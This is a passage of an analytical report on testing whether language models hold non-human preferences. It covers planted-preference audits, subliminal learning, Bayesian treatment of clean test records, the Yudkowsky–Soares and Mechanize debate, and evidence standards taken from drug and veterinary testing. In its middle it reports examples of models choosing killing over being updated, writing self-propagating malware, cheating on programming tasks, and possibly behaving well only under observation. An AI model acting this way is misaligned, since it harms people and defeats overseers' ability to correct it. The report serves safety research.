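Some evidence suggests that planting a preference does not always make it easier to detect. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models from the Italian food study's collection with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into next-word predictions. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Crude training can damage a model, and the damage may obscure the planted preference. Audit developers can also plant preferences in several ways and focus on the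 success rate for the versions that are hardest to detect. A preference that arises without being planted may be easier to find in one respect, because nobody has trained the model to deny it.

These points make planted preferences worth using, but the success rate at finding them is not a reliable estimate of the success rate at finding natural ones. To measure that, researchers would need a set of natural preferences they already knew about, and a complete set would make the audit unnecessary.

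### Preferences hidden in numbers

Investigators may also have access to a model's training data, but even a careful reading may not reveal every strange preference the data could produce. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025, when they first reported subliminal learning.

In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves, say, cats and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They remove badly formatted answers and train a "student" model on the rest. Although the data contain only numbers, the student may start naming cats as its favourite animal. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that researchers have found the effect in models from OpenAI and in Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. According to its title, the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a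 common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights instead of changing them all.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to recover the hidden preference in words. Let $s^*$ be the instruction that the teacher received and $s$ any other candidate. The expected error of a model that tries to predict the teacher's answers while following $s$ is

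$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a request for numbers, $p$ gives the probabilities of the possible answers, and $H$ measures how unpredictable the answers are. The first term does not depend on $s$. The second measures how much the answer probabilities differ between $s$ and $s^*$. It is zero when $s = s^*$ and, under mild conditions, positive otherwise. With enough data, one can therefore identify the instruction that produced the numbers, even though a person reading them would see no sign of it.

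Finding that instruction among all possible texts is hard. The method, SALVE, first replaces the instruction's words with 128 lists of numbers and tunes these until the model predicts the data well. It then asks the model to repeat its instructions in ordinary language. It builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. An earlier method that also asks the model to put tuned numbers into words succeeded in 7 of 20, and seven other methods never succeeded. A model given the recovered texts as instructions named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original instruction and 4% with no instruction.

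SALVE also recovered the animal from data that did not change the student. For example, two Llama models showed almost no subliminal learning under standard training, but they did show it when the researchers trained only their embeddings, the numbers that represent each token on input. The effect therefore does not seem to require LoRA.

The method was much less reliable when the teacher got its preference from steering rather than from an instruction. In about a third of those runs, the search considered a text that named the animal but rejected it, often perhaps because a more generic text predicted the data better. Hu and colleagues warn that a short text may capture only the most noticeable effects of a dataset. They studied only datasets deliberately made to have a hidden effect.

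Liking cats is an ordinary human preference, but people don't acquire it by reading lists of numbers. Developers who train a model on another model's output therefore can't assume the data is safe because it looks harmless. Training on human text is also a weaker reason to expect human-like preferences in such a model, because some of what it learns may have no visible connection to the text.

### Selection for what people can understand

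Researchers usually publish the internal findings that make sense to them. A team may inspect hundreds of features and publish only the few that match familiar ideas such as honesty or regulation, which would make the model look more human-like than it is. A non-human preference may have no short description in human terms, so it is especially likely to go unreported.

Some tools discard results that have no recognizable theme. The sparse autoencoder tool in *AuditBench*, for example, has a language model judge whether the features active at each point share a theme, and drops the points where they don't. Sheshadri and colleagues reasonably regard the dropped points as probable noise, but the filter could also remove evidence of non-human preferences, because the images that some models strongly prefer look like noise to people too.

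Published successes may also make the tools seem more revealing than they are. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which a tool for describing activations had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data included translated questions with untranslated answers. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

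The best answer to this problem is to judge internal evidence by how well it predicts the model's choices instead of by how much sense it makes to people. Researchers can decide in advance which choices to predict, include contexts that weren't picked for being easy to explain, and publish the failures, as Gilg and colleagues did with steering on Qwen. A probe is useful here because people don't need to understand its weights to test its predictions. If it gave a meaningless-looking image an unusually high score, researchers could test whether the model chose that image over other options, even if they had no idea why it would.

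## How much a clean test record should count

If a team tests a model with paired choices, automated search and audits of its internal activity, and finds no non-human preference, the team should be more confident that the model has none, though the result is not proof. How much more confident depends on how likely the tests were to find such a preference if the model had one, and on how likely the model was to have one before testing. People who study AI risk disagree sharply about the second likelihood.

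### Absence of evidence

Absence of evidence is usually evidence of absence, despite the popular saying. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no car has excellent evidence that there is no car in it, but seeing no spider is poor evidence that there is none, because spiders are easy to miss.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer calls this the Probabilistic View, on which absence of evidence is evidence of absence when we would strongly expect to find some. The geologist Dugald Bell, whom a colleague credited with the saying in the 1890s, reasoned the same way when he denied that the sea had covered the land during the ice age, because it would have left traces all over the country and there were hardly any.

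Even a poor search provides a little evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, explains why on the website Read the Sequences. Let $N$ be the hypothesis that the model has a non-human preference, $F$ the event that the tests find one, and $C$ a clean record. Then

$$P(N) = P(F)\,P(N \mid F) + P(C)\,P(N \mid C).$$

The probability of $N$ before testing is a weighted average of its probability after a finding and its probability after a clean record, so it lies between them. If a finding would raise the probability of $N$, a clean record must therefore lower it.

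To calculate by how much, let $p$ be the probability of $N$ before testing and $d$ the detection power of all the tests together. A model with a non-human preference gets a clean record with probability $1-d$. If the tests never raise false alarms, a model without one always gets a clean record. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(N \mid C) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + 1 - p}.$$

Someone who starts with $p = 0.5$ should end at 0.44 if the detection power is 0.2, and at 0.05 if it is 0.95. The table gives results for other starting points.

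| Probability before testing | After a clean record, $d = 0.2$ | $d = 0.5$ | $d = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

A clean record multiplies the odds of $N$ by $1-d$. If $d$ is zero, as it is for a preference confined to untested contexts, the odds stay the same. The saying is strictly true only in this case.

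False alarms weaken the evidence from a clean record. If the tests would flag a model without non-human preferences with probability $f$, a clean record multiplies the odds by $(1-d)/(1-f)$ instead. With $d = 0.95$ and $f = 0.5$, a starting probability of 0.5 that the model has non-human preferences would fall to 0.09. If $d$ and $f$ were equal, a clean record would not change the odds.

Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions can detect different preferences. Ten independent tests that each have a detection power of 0.2 would together have a power of $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89. But if every test could detect only the same fifth of the possible preferences, ten tests would still have a power of 0.2. Someone who initially put the probability of a preference at 0.5 would still end at 0.44 after ten clean results.

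### Preferences nobody has imagined

The formula is only as good as the value of $d$ we put into it. Audits with planted preferences measure $d$ for the kinds that researchers thought of planting. What we need is an average over all the kinds of non-human preference that the model might have. If a share $w$ of the probability belongs to kinds that people have imagined, then

$$d = w\,d_{\text{imagined}} + (1-w)\,d_{\text{unimagined}}.$$

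Suppose that $w$ is one half and that the tests catch imagined preferences 95% of the time. If they catch unimagined preferences equally often, a clean record lowers a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.05. If they never catch unimagined preferences, $d$ is only 0.475, and a clean record lowers the same starting probability to 0.34.

Nobody can measure $d_{\text{unimagined}}$ directly, because a researcher would have to plant a preference that nobody had imagined, and planting it requires imagining it first. One team can test how well another finds preferences it didn't expect, but both teams consist of people, who may overlook the same possibilities. $w$ is also a guess, since we can't count what we haven't thought of.

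$d_{\text{unimagined}}$ can still be greater than zero. The search for images that models strongly prefer worked without anyone having to guess what those images would look like. Such a search can find surprising preferences, but only among the kinds of input that someone decided to search.

Brewer thinks researchers can be right to treat absence as evidence even when they would not expect to find anything, a position Brewer calls the Pragmatic View. In the geological case, very old parts of the rock record lack certain rocks that form when one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another. The record is so patchy that their absence may mean little. But a geologist who takes it seriously has to ask whether erosion would have destroyed those rocks, and that question may lead to discoveries.

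The same approach would be useful for models. A team that treats its clean record as evidence has to explain how a non-human preference would have shown up in its tests, and whether its judges would have recognised it. These questions are worth investigating, but asking them does not raise $d$. The Pragmatic View is a reason to take a weak clean record seriously as a starting point for research, but not to be more confident in the model until that research is done.

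### Why Yudkowsky and Soares start high

When $d$ is uncertain, a lot depends on $p$. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we should expect strange preferences from the start. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* compares an AI that deeply wants to help with one that has stranger drives, which coincide with helpfulness only in typical conditions. Both would be helpful in typical cases, so we have to look at unusual ones to tell them apart.

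They argue that training a model on pleasant answers makes it give pleasant answers, whatever its underlying motives. A model's insistence that it is friendly is weak evidence, because developers trained it until it said so. A model does not become a sea captain by playing one, and they see no reason to assume that it becomes kind by playing a kind assistant. Behaviour in strange and high-pressure situations is stronger evidence, because it can diverge from what the developers wanted.

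Yudkowsky and Soares report that models often behave badly in such situations. In a hypothetical scenario from Anthropic, nine of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update. An early version of Claude Opus 4 tried to write self-propagating malware. Chatbots have also fed users' delusions, although models readily call this harmful when asked about it in the abstract. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI can know what friendly behaviour is without behaving that way. They allow that ChatGPT may merely lose track of what it knows six hours into a conversation.

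They think $p$ is high and $d$ is low for ordinary tests. They do not give numbers, but if someone started with $p = 0.99$ and gave the tests a detection power of $d = 0.2$, a clean record would barely change their estimate.

### Whether the theory can be tested

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this theory could fit almost any behaviour. They argue that a theory about what training produces should predict something about existing models, because nobody can now test a theory that predicts only how future superintelligent systems will behave. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence.

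Some critics compare the argument that a well-behaved model may be hiding alien motives to suspicion of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could lead someone to share cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of such a plan we have no reason to take it seriously. The critics think the same applies to the model.

The cookies do little to rule out a poisoner, who would bring them too. We eat them because we have known many coworkers, and hardly any were poisoners. The analogy therefore assumes a low $p$ without justifying it. We have much less experience with a new kind of mind.

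Barnett and colleagues are more convincing about the examples. The supplement lists six main cases, including Grok's antisemitism, ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's cheating on programming tasks, and attributes them to "alien drives". They point out that all of these behaviours are distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person. This seems right on the question of whether models have non-human preferences, because flattery and cheating, though they may be dangerous, are well within the human range.

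A second list in the same supplement contains a better example, which their essay does not discuss. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, GPT-5 writes terrible prose that other language models consider delightful. If models reliably chose this prose over writing that people prefer, and no group of human readers shared that taste, this would be a non-human preference in an ordinary context. Establishing this would require a comparison with a range of human readers, since some people also admire obscure prose.

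S.K.'s forum reply, *Mechanize Work’s essay on unfalsifiable doom*, addresses the point that people interact with AIs millions of times a day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. S.K. argues that no known model was capable of taking over, so none had anything to gain by trying. If this is right, the absence of attempts is poor evidence about what models would want if they could succeed.

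Another reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay, argues that the case for AI risk is partly logical and can be made before there is data. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a sufficiently capable AI might too, even if no present model can. This is a fair reason for concern, but it shows only that deception is possible, not that $p$ is close to one.

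The complaint about testing also applies to both sides. If the theory of alien drives and a more optimistic theory predict the same present behaviour, good behaviour now is not evidence for one over the other.

### Learning from good cases as well as bad ones

Carlsmith gives a reason for a lower $p$ that does depend on how developers build these models. Because pre-training uses so much human text, a model has to understand concepts like honesty and helpfulness early on. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but later training is more likely to build the model's motives around the concept if it is available early.

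Carlsmith uses "human-like" more broadly than this report does, to cover any motive built from human concepts. An AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would count as human-like in that sense if it understood paperclips as we do, but this report would call its preference non-human. The early availability of human concepts therefore makes it more likely that we can understand what a model wants, but is weaker evidence that it wants what people want.

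Carlsmith says that normal behaviour should count as evidence as well as bizarre behaviour, and this applies to public incidents too. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, told a reporter that he was the only person it had ever loved. Anyone who took this as evidence that alignment is hard should count the scarcity of similar incidents as evidence that it is easier. This follows from the rule Yudkowsky explained for clean records, that a result can raise a probability only if its absence would lower it.

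The two adjustments need not be the same size. Suppose a model with strange motives has a 10% chance of causing a notorious incident, and a model without them has a 1% chance. An incident would multiply the odds of strange motives by ten, while an uneventful release would multiply them by only $0.90/0.99$, or about 0.91. A person who reacts strongly to one bad case and barely to one good case may therefore be reasoning correctly. But if we ask whether a training method tends to produce strange motives, and treat each release as independent evidence, about 24 uneventful releases would cancel one incident.

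This calculation assumes that incidents come to light. If a model with strange motives could behave well whenever anyone was watching, an uneventful release would be almost as likely with such a model as with any other, and even many uneventful releases would be weak evidence against strange motives. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept the rule and still learn little from good behaviour in ordinary conditions. But they could not dismiss good behaviour under pressure, since they chose that as the revealing test.

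### How far present models are evidence about later ones

Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that what we learn from current models will hold for superintelligent ones. A new algorithm could produce AIs that barely resemble present models, or AIs might modify themselves. In a passage of their book quoted by Barnett and colleagues, they say that engineers can test their ideas only before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work on the first try once it is.

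Barnett and colleagues doubt that the division will be so sharp. They expect AIs to pass through an intermediate stage in which, like Microsoft, they are too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but could not take over the world. Problems would then appear while people could still correct them. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

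We can put this disagreement into numbers. Suppose that tests have reduced the probability of a non-human preference in one model from $p$ to $q$. With probability $t$, its successor is the same in every respect that matters. Otherwise, we know no more about the successor than we knew about the first model before testing. The probability that the successor has a non-human preference is then

$$tq + (1-t)p.$$

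With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.05$, this is about 0.10 if $t$ is 0.9 and 0.41 if $t$ is 0.2. Barnett and colleagues expect something like the first case because they expect changes to be gradual. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something closer to the second, at least for the change that matters most.

A low $t$ also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case, because it makes bad behaviour in present models less informative about later ones. They can reply that the list of failures shows what current training methods tend to produce. But if a new method replaces the current ones, those failures become much weaker evidence about later models, as do the cases of good behaviour.

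### Whether training resembles natural selection

Part of the case for a high $p$ comes from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and prehistoric people did this fairly well. But once birth control was available, people used it and birth rates fell sharply. They had wanted things that, in their old environment, led to children, rather than to pass on their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce the same kind of gap between what developers reward and what an AI pursues.

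Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains very little of the information in a brain and nothing that the person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every weight directly to reduce errors on the training data. They think gradient descent is closer to how people learn. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will fairly predictably come to think so too.

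A commenter on the forum copy objects that access to every weight doesn't give developers fine control. They choose a fairly simple measure of error and a standard rule for adjusting the weights, and instructions that simple would fit easily into DNA. Developers don't know which weights would produce the motives they want. S.K. adds that upbringing is not so reliable either, since people have sex outside marriage in societies that condemn it.

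Carlsmith identifies a difference that seems more important. Until recently, humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them care about it directly. A language model, by contrast, has the concept of honesty long before its training ends. Evolution also included no check on what people wanted. An investigator could have offered our ancestors a few unusual choices and discovered early on that they did not value reproduction for its own sake.

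The analogy with evolution is good evidence that a process can reward one thing and produce a desire for another, but poor evidence of how often this happens when developers can choose the data, test the result and train again. It also doesn't establish whether the resulting preferences would be non-human, because the preferences behind birth control use are human ones.

### What each side would accept against itself

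Carlsmith describes the kind of case that would most directly confirm the fear of alien motives, in which an AI concludes in its private reasoning that its favourite world is worthless to humans and schemes to take over for that reason. Carlsmith had seen no such case when writing in 2025, but warned that this could change fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not name an observation in the supplement that would refute their view, but their argument implies one. They cite the ease of jailbreaking as a sign that training has changed little beneath the surface, and note that expert users often jailbreak a model within hours of its release. If models began to behave well in the strangest situations that determined people could devise, this should count against the view. It would be a serious weakness if its defenders replied that those situations were not strange enough.

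Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They attribute the bad cases to "human drives", but people have done so many strange and terrible things that this could explain almost anything. For a fair test, they would have to say in advance what would count as non-human. S.K. suggests GPT-4o's apparent obsession with spirals, and says two Claude models share it. A human mystic might share it too, so this example would need a comparison with people. The images that look like noise are a stronger candidate, at least for the models that prefer them. Barnett and colleagues would probably reply that these images are adversarial inputs, and that they see no reason to expect future AIs to face inputs selected to cause trouble. The preferences could still be non-human, even if this makes them less important in practice.

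### Who has to prove what

Barnett and colleagues think the burden of proof lies with those who predict catastrophe, because that prediction is extreme and the evidence for it is weak. S.K. thinks it lies with those who want to build the system. S.K. argues that if a superintelligence had a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, it would still be wrong to build it until the chance of genocide was negligible.

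These positions are compatible because one is about what to believe and the other is about what to do. Neither side's belief can be assumed correct, so both sides should state a $p$ and a $d$ and accept the result.

For decisions, the stakes matter too. Suppose that using a model brings a benefit $B$, and that a non-human preference, if the model has one, will cause a loss $L$. Using the model is worthwhile on average only if

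$$q < \frac{B}{L},$$

where $q$ is the probability that remains after testing. If the loss would be ten times the benefit, $q$ has to be below 0.1, and a clean record that leaves it at 0.05 is good enough. If the loss would be 10,000 times the benefit, the same record is far from enough. The burden of proof is therefore heavier for a system that could do great harm, even if it is no more likely than others to have a strange preference.

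### Acceptable behaviour on the inputs a model meets

The inequality assumes that any non-human preference will cause the loss. Carlsmith rejects this assumption because strange behaviour on some inputs need not extend to the inputs an AI meets in use. The most important inputs are those that give the AI a chance to act against its instructions in a dangerous way. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make when pictures are specially altered, but many are reliable enough in ordinary use.

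Let $r$ be the probability that a non-human preference, if there is one, leads to unacceptable behaviour on an input the model receives. The probability of harm is then $qr$ instead of $q$. If a weak set of tests leaves $q$ at 0.44 and $r$ is one in a thousand, the probability of harm is 0.00044. A developer could therefore have good reason to use a model that probably has a non-human preference, provided there was also good evidence that $r$ was small.

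Carlsmith imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI may still be honest in every new situation. People also differ slightly on what counts as a lie, and we can often trust them anyway.

How an AI uses the concept also matters. A program needs a less exact idea of a cat to recognise cats in photographs than to create the most cat-like image possible. Carlsmith thinks a rule against dishonest actions is more like recognition. An honest person rejects lies and then chooses among the remaining actions on other grounds, without trying to find the most honest one. If safe AIs reject dangerous actions in the same way, small errors in their concepts may do little harm.

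But an AI's abilities affect which inputs it encounters. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent AI "would constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would be more intelligent and have more options. An AI that pursues a goal also searches for ways to achieve it. Suppose an AI is told to make money and cares about schmonesty. If some profitable fraud is dishonest but not "schmishonest", the search is likely to find it, just as automated search finds images that a random sample would miss. The value of $r$ measured in ordinary use could then be far too low.

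Carlsmith accepts that such searches are a real problem, but points out that an AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty could also look for harmful plans that involve no lies. Alien concepts are therefore not the only source of the problem, though they make it harder to predict where the gaps will be. Developers could also make the step from testing to use smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares expect by increasing an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, testing it thoroughly at its new level, and then giving it more freedom.

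This works only if developers keep to that order and the AI does not behave well in tests just to mislead them. Carlsmith worries about both kinds of failure and thinks we should try very hard not to depend on superintelligent AIs with alien motives. For a model that sorts a company's invoices, developers can sample the inputs it will receive and estimate $r$ fairly well. For an AI that makes its own plans over several years, they would have to predict which situations it will create.

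## What standards of evidence could apply

Claims about a model's preferences could meet standards similar to those used to approve generic drugs or declare a country free of a cattle disease. Regulators approve generics without proof that they work exactly like the originals, and governments declare a country disease-free without testing every animal. In each case, someone decides in advance how large a difference, or how common an infection, would matter, then collects enough data to show that the actual level is probably lower. Some of the assumptions behind these standards fail for language models.

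### Matching within a margin

A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the drug works about as well as the original. Finding no significant difference is not enough to show a match, for drugs or for models. *Conditional equivalence testing* describes an equivalence test as essentially the ordinary significance test with the hypotheses reversed. The test assumes that the drugs differ by more than a fixed margin, rather than that they are the same, and whoever claims a match must produce enough data to reject that assumption.

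In practice, this uses the same confidence interval check as a comparison of a model with people, usually at the 90% level. *Accuracy of final canine retraction with and without a palatal power arm*, a trial of two ways of moving teeth, set the margins at half a millimetre and 1.5 degrees, based on what matters clinically and what the researchers could measure. Margins like these can't be derived from statistics alone, and *baymedr* recommends leaving the choice to experts in the field or to regulatory guidelines.

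Suppose a company wants its booking assistant to choose a cheap, slow train over a fast, expensive one as often as passengers do, to within five percentage points. In a test, 60% of passengers pick the cheap train and the model picks it 62% of the time. With 200 choices each from passengers and the model, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −6 to +10 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but the company has not shown a match because the interval extends beyond the five-point limit. With 2,000 choices each, the interval runs from about −0.5 to +4.5 points, so the company has shown a match within that limit.

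A large sample is not enough if the test can't detect real differences, a problem that *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* calls a lack of assay sensitivity. If the questions about trains were so confusing that everyone answered almost at random, the passengers and the model would match because both would pick the cheap train about half the time. The company could check for this by asking the same questions of a model trained to avoid cheap trains. If that model also matched the passengers, the test would be unable to detect even a difference that the company had created on purpose.

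### Freedom from disease

Equivalence testing compares averages, so it could miss a rare oddity. Ruling out non-human preferences is closer to the problem vets face in showing that a country is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal, which is impossible. Vets instead choose a design prevalence, the lowest level of infection that their survey must be able to detect. They then assume that the disease is present at or above that level, and try to reject that assumption.

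The probability that the survey would find the disease at that level is its surveillance sensitivity. For $n$ randomly chosen herds, a design prevalence $\pi$ and a test that detects an infected herd with probability $s$, it is

$$S = 1 - (1 - s\pi)^n.$$

This is the calculation behind the rule of three, with an imperfect test and a threshold chosen beforehand. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* uses a design prevalence of 3.5% of herds and a test sensitivity of 80%, so each herd has a 2.8% chance of testing positive. Testing 106 herds is enough to bring $S$ to 95%.

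If all 106 herds test negative, the vets may say that the disease, if present, probably affects fewer than 3.5% of herds. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* describes such a result as a 95% probability that the disease is below the chosen level. This slightly overstates the result, because 95% is the probability that the survey would detect the disease if it were at that level. The probability that the disease is rarer than that also depends on what we knew before the survey.

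The choice of threshold can decide the result. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* reports on 22 years of monitoring and three years of targeted tests for chlamydia infection in koalas on an Australian island. The data supported freedom from infection with 95% confidence at a design prevalence of 2%, but not at 1%.

Some officials have also changed their wording to fit the evidence. Scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, has a long incubation period and cannot be diagnosed in a living animal. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that EU law therefore now refers to countries with a negligible risk of classical scrapie instead of countries free of it.

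Vets testing for an infection can expect it to reach some minimum prevalence if it is present at all, because infections spread. Researchers studying language models lack this reason to expect a minimum, since a non-human preference in one context need not spread to any other. They can still choose a design prevalence of one in a thousand, but that figure would reflect only the level they care about detecting, not how common such preferences would be if the model had them.

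Vets can also follow up a positive result until they know whether it is real, so they usually treat the overall false-alarm rate as zero. But no laboratory test can settle whether a model's odd choice is non-human.

Test sensitivity is another difficulty. The test for lumpy skin disease detected 83% of cases under experimental conditions but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. If 59% were right, the survey of 106 herds would have a surveillance sensitivity of 89% instead of 95%. Later field trials found 75–80%, so the vets could correct their estimate. For language models, audits with planted preferences give only something like the experimental figure.

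Finally, a negative result goes out of date. In the koala study, the estimated probability that the island was free of infection, at a design prevalence of 2%, was 96% if the infection had a 7% chance of reaching the island each year, but 88% if the chance was 20%. Similarly, a change to a model's weights or instructions could introduce a preference that was absent when the model was tested, and some developers make such changes far more often than once a year.

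Meletis and colleagues point out that standard assumptions fail for cattle too, since animals are not all equally likely to be infected or tested. Vets therefore test the riskiest herds more often. An automated search can do much the same with a model's contexts, provided the team reports the search results separately from those of a random sample.

### What researchers ask of animals

The methods so far rely on our being able to recognise a preference. Researchers who study farm animals have worked on this problem for decades, because they can't ask a pig why it chose a particular pen. *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) describes what went wrong in early experiments and how researchers responded.

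One early mistake in studying animal preferences was to ask questions that were too simple. Pigs like straw for foraging but hardly care about it while they are drinking. They rest on it in a cool room and avoid it in a warm one. The result of a single experiment on whether pigs prefer straw therefore depends on the conditions, so researchers have to vary them.

Researchers also have to vary the method. In one experiment, sows about to give birth tended to choose the narrowest of three stalls, and in another they strongly preferred the widest. The narrow stalls in the first experiment had solid walls and open ends, so the sows may have liked the seclusion, or the chance to walk straight through without backing out. Fraser and Matthews recommend "constructive replication", which means repeating an experiment with a somewhat different method to see whether the conclusion still holds.

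Another standard is to test how hard animals will work for something, because an experiment that requires no effort may detect a preference that is real but trivial. When pigs had to press a plate with their noses up to 30 times for food instead of once, they pressed more and got about as much food as before. When the reward was contact with another pig, they did not increase their pressing enough to get as much contact as before. Hens seemed to want to bathe in dust about as much as they wanted to eat after three hours without food.

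An animal's willingness to work or risk harm for a reward can have more than one explanation. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* points out that an animal in a dull cage may enjoy pressing the lever that delivers a reward, and so appear to value the reward more than it does. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) discusses a worm with 302 neurons that is more likely to cross a harmful chemical barrier if the smell of food is stronger and the barrier weaker. A few neurons that add up signals for and against moving forward can explain this. Brown and Birch are concerned with sentience, but their example also shows that two creatures can make similar trade-offs through very different mechanisms.

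Researchers can also vary the conditions and the method when they test language models, which is much easier than building another set of stalls. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave four models a wellbeing questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. Claude Opus 4 averaged 178. It averaged 204 when asked to put its answers in a code block, and 195 when told to dislike cats. Its answers within each version were consistent with each other, so a researcher who used only one version would have found a coherent but misleading result.

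Preference tests need a separate control for familiarity. Sows at first strongly preferred concrete floors, which they knew, but the preference weakened over several weeks as they tried the alternatives. A model becomes familiar with options through its training data, so researchers should check whether it chooses an option only because that option appears more often in text.

Tests that use prices are harder to apply to language models. Tagliabue and Dung let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms containing letters. One room had letters on topics the model had said it liked, and another had letters criticising the model. They then either charged the model 20 coins to enter the favourite room and 2 to enter the critical one, or paid it 2 coins to enter the favourite room and 20 to enter the critical one.

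| Model | Favourite topics, no coins | With entry fees | With rewards for entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |

The percentages are shares of the letters read. Without coins, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read letters from its favourite room 26% of the time, hardly more than chance. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold difference in price should have driven the share close to zero, so the remaining 25% or more suggests a strong preference. But nobody had told the models what the coins were worth, and one fee gave access to every letter in the room. Some models entered and left repeatedly just to collect coins. Food can be used to measure what else a hungry hen wants because the hen wants food, but researchers would have to establish that a model wants coins before using them in the same way.

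The most important new control is for imitation, because of the gaming problem. Researchers should use choices with little precedent in the training text, such as those between invented currencies. Another approach, which Brown and Birch suggest, is to compare how the model's and people's exchange rates shift between contexts. This would be more informative than comparing the rates in one context, because different mechanisms may produce different rates in different contexts.

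### A ladder of claims

These standards suggest four claims that a study could make about human-likeness, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Match in named contexts | A human group that faces the same choice, a margin fixed in advance, an interval inside it, and several wordings of the question | In these contexts, the model's choices matched this group's within this margin. |
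| Bounded rate | A random sample from a defined set of uses, a definition of a non-human choice, and a judge whose rate of misses the team has measured | In these uses, the rate of such choices is below this bound, with 95% confidence. |
| Clean search | A search that has found a known share of planted preferences, reported for each kind | A search that finds this share of these kinds of preference found none. |
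| Successful prediction | A dated prediction, new contexts chosen by someone else, and human data for those contexts | Earlier results correctly predicted the model's choices in this many of these new contexts. |

Each claim goes further beyond the observed choices than the one before it, but establishing one does not establish those before it. For example, a search that finds no instances of a preference does not set an upper limit on how often that preference occurs.

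Suppose the company with the booking assistant wants to announce that "this model prefers what people prefer". That claim doesn't specify which preference, which people or which contexts. The comparison with 2,000 passengers supports a much narrower claim, that on average the assistant chose cheap trains as often as a panel of British passengers did, to within five percentage points. It does not show that the assistant's choices matched those of each passenger.

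To bound the rate of odd bookings, the company has to decide what counts as odd, which requests to cover, over what period, and the highest rate it would accept. Vets decide the same four things before a survey. The company might count a booking as odd if nobody on the panel would accept it for the same request, and sample 3,000 of September's requests at random. If it finds no odd bookings, and its judge would notice 80% of them, the upper bound on the rate is $3/(0.8 \times 3{,}000)$, or about one in 800.

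To test its search method, the company could ask another firm to train an odd travel preference into each of 40 copies of the assistant. If the company's investigators find 32 of the 40 preferences, the estimated detection power is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 91%. If they then find nothing in the real assistant, the company can report that result along with the kinds of planted preference they missed.

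The company could also publish a prediction that the assistant will match passengers within the same margin in ten countries chosen by a consumer group. If the assistant does so in nine, the company has some evidence that the match extends beyond the contexts it had already tested, and it should report the tenth country too. The prediction must also be one that could easily fail. A prediction that the assistant will choose the cheaper of two otherwise identical trains is almost certain to succeed, so its success would provide very little evidence.

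If the company has done only the comparison and the random sample, it can say, "In September, this version of our assistant chose cheap trains as often as 2,000 British passengers did, to within five percentage points, and fewer than one in 800 of its bookings would have been unacceptable to all of them (95% confidence)." This claim is less catchy than the original, but another team could check it.

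### How strict the standard should be

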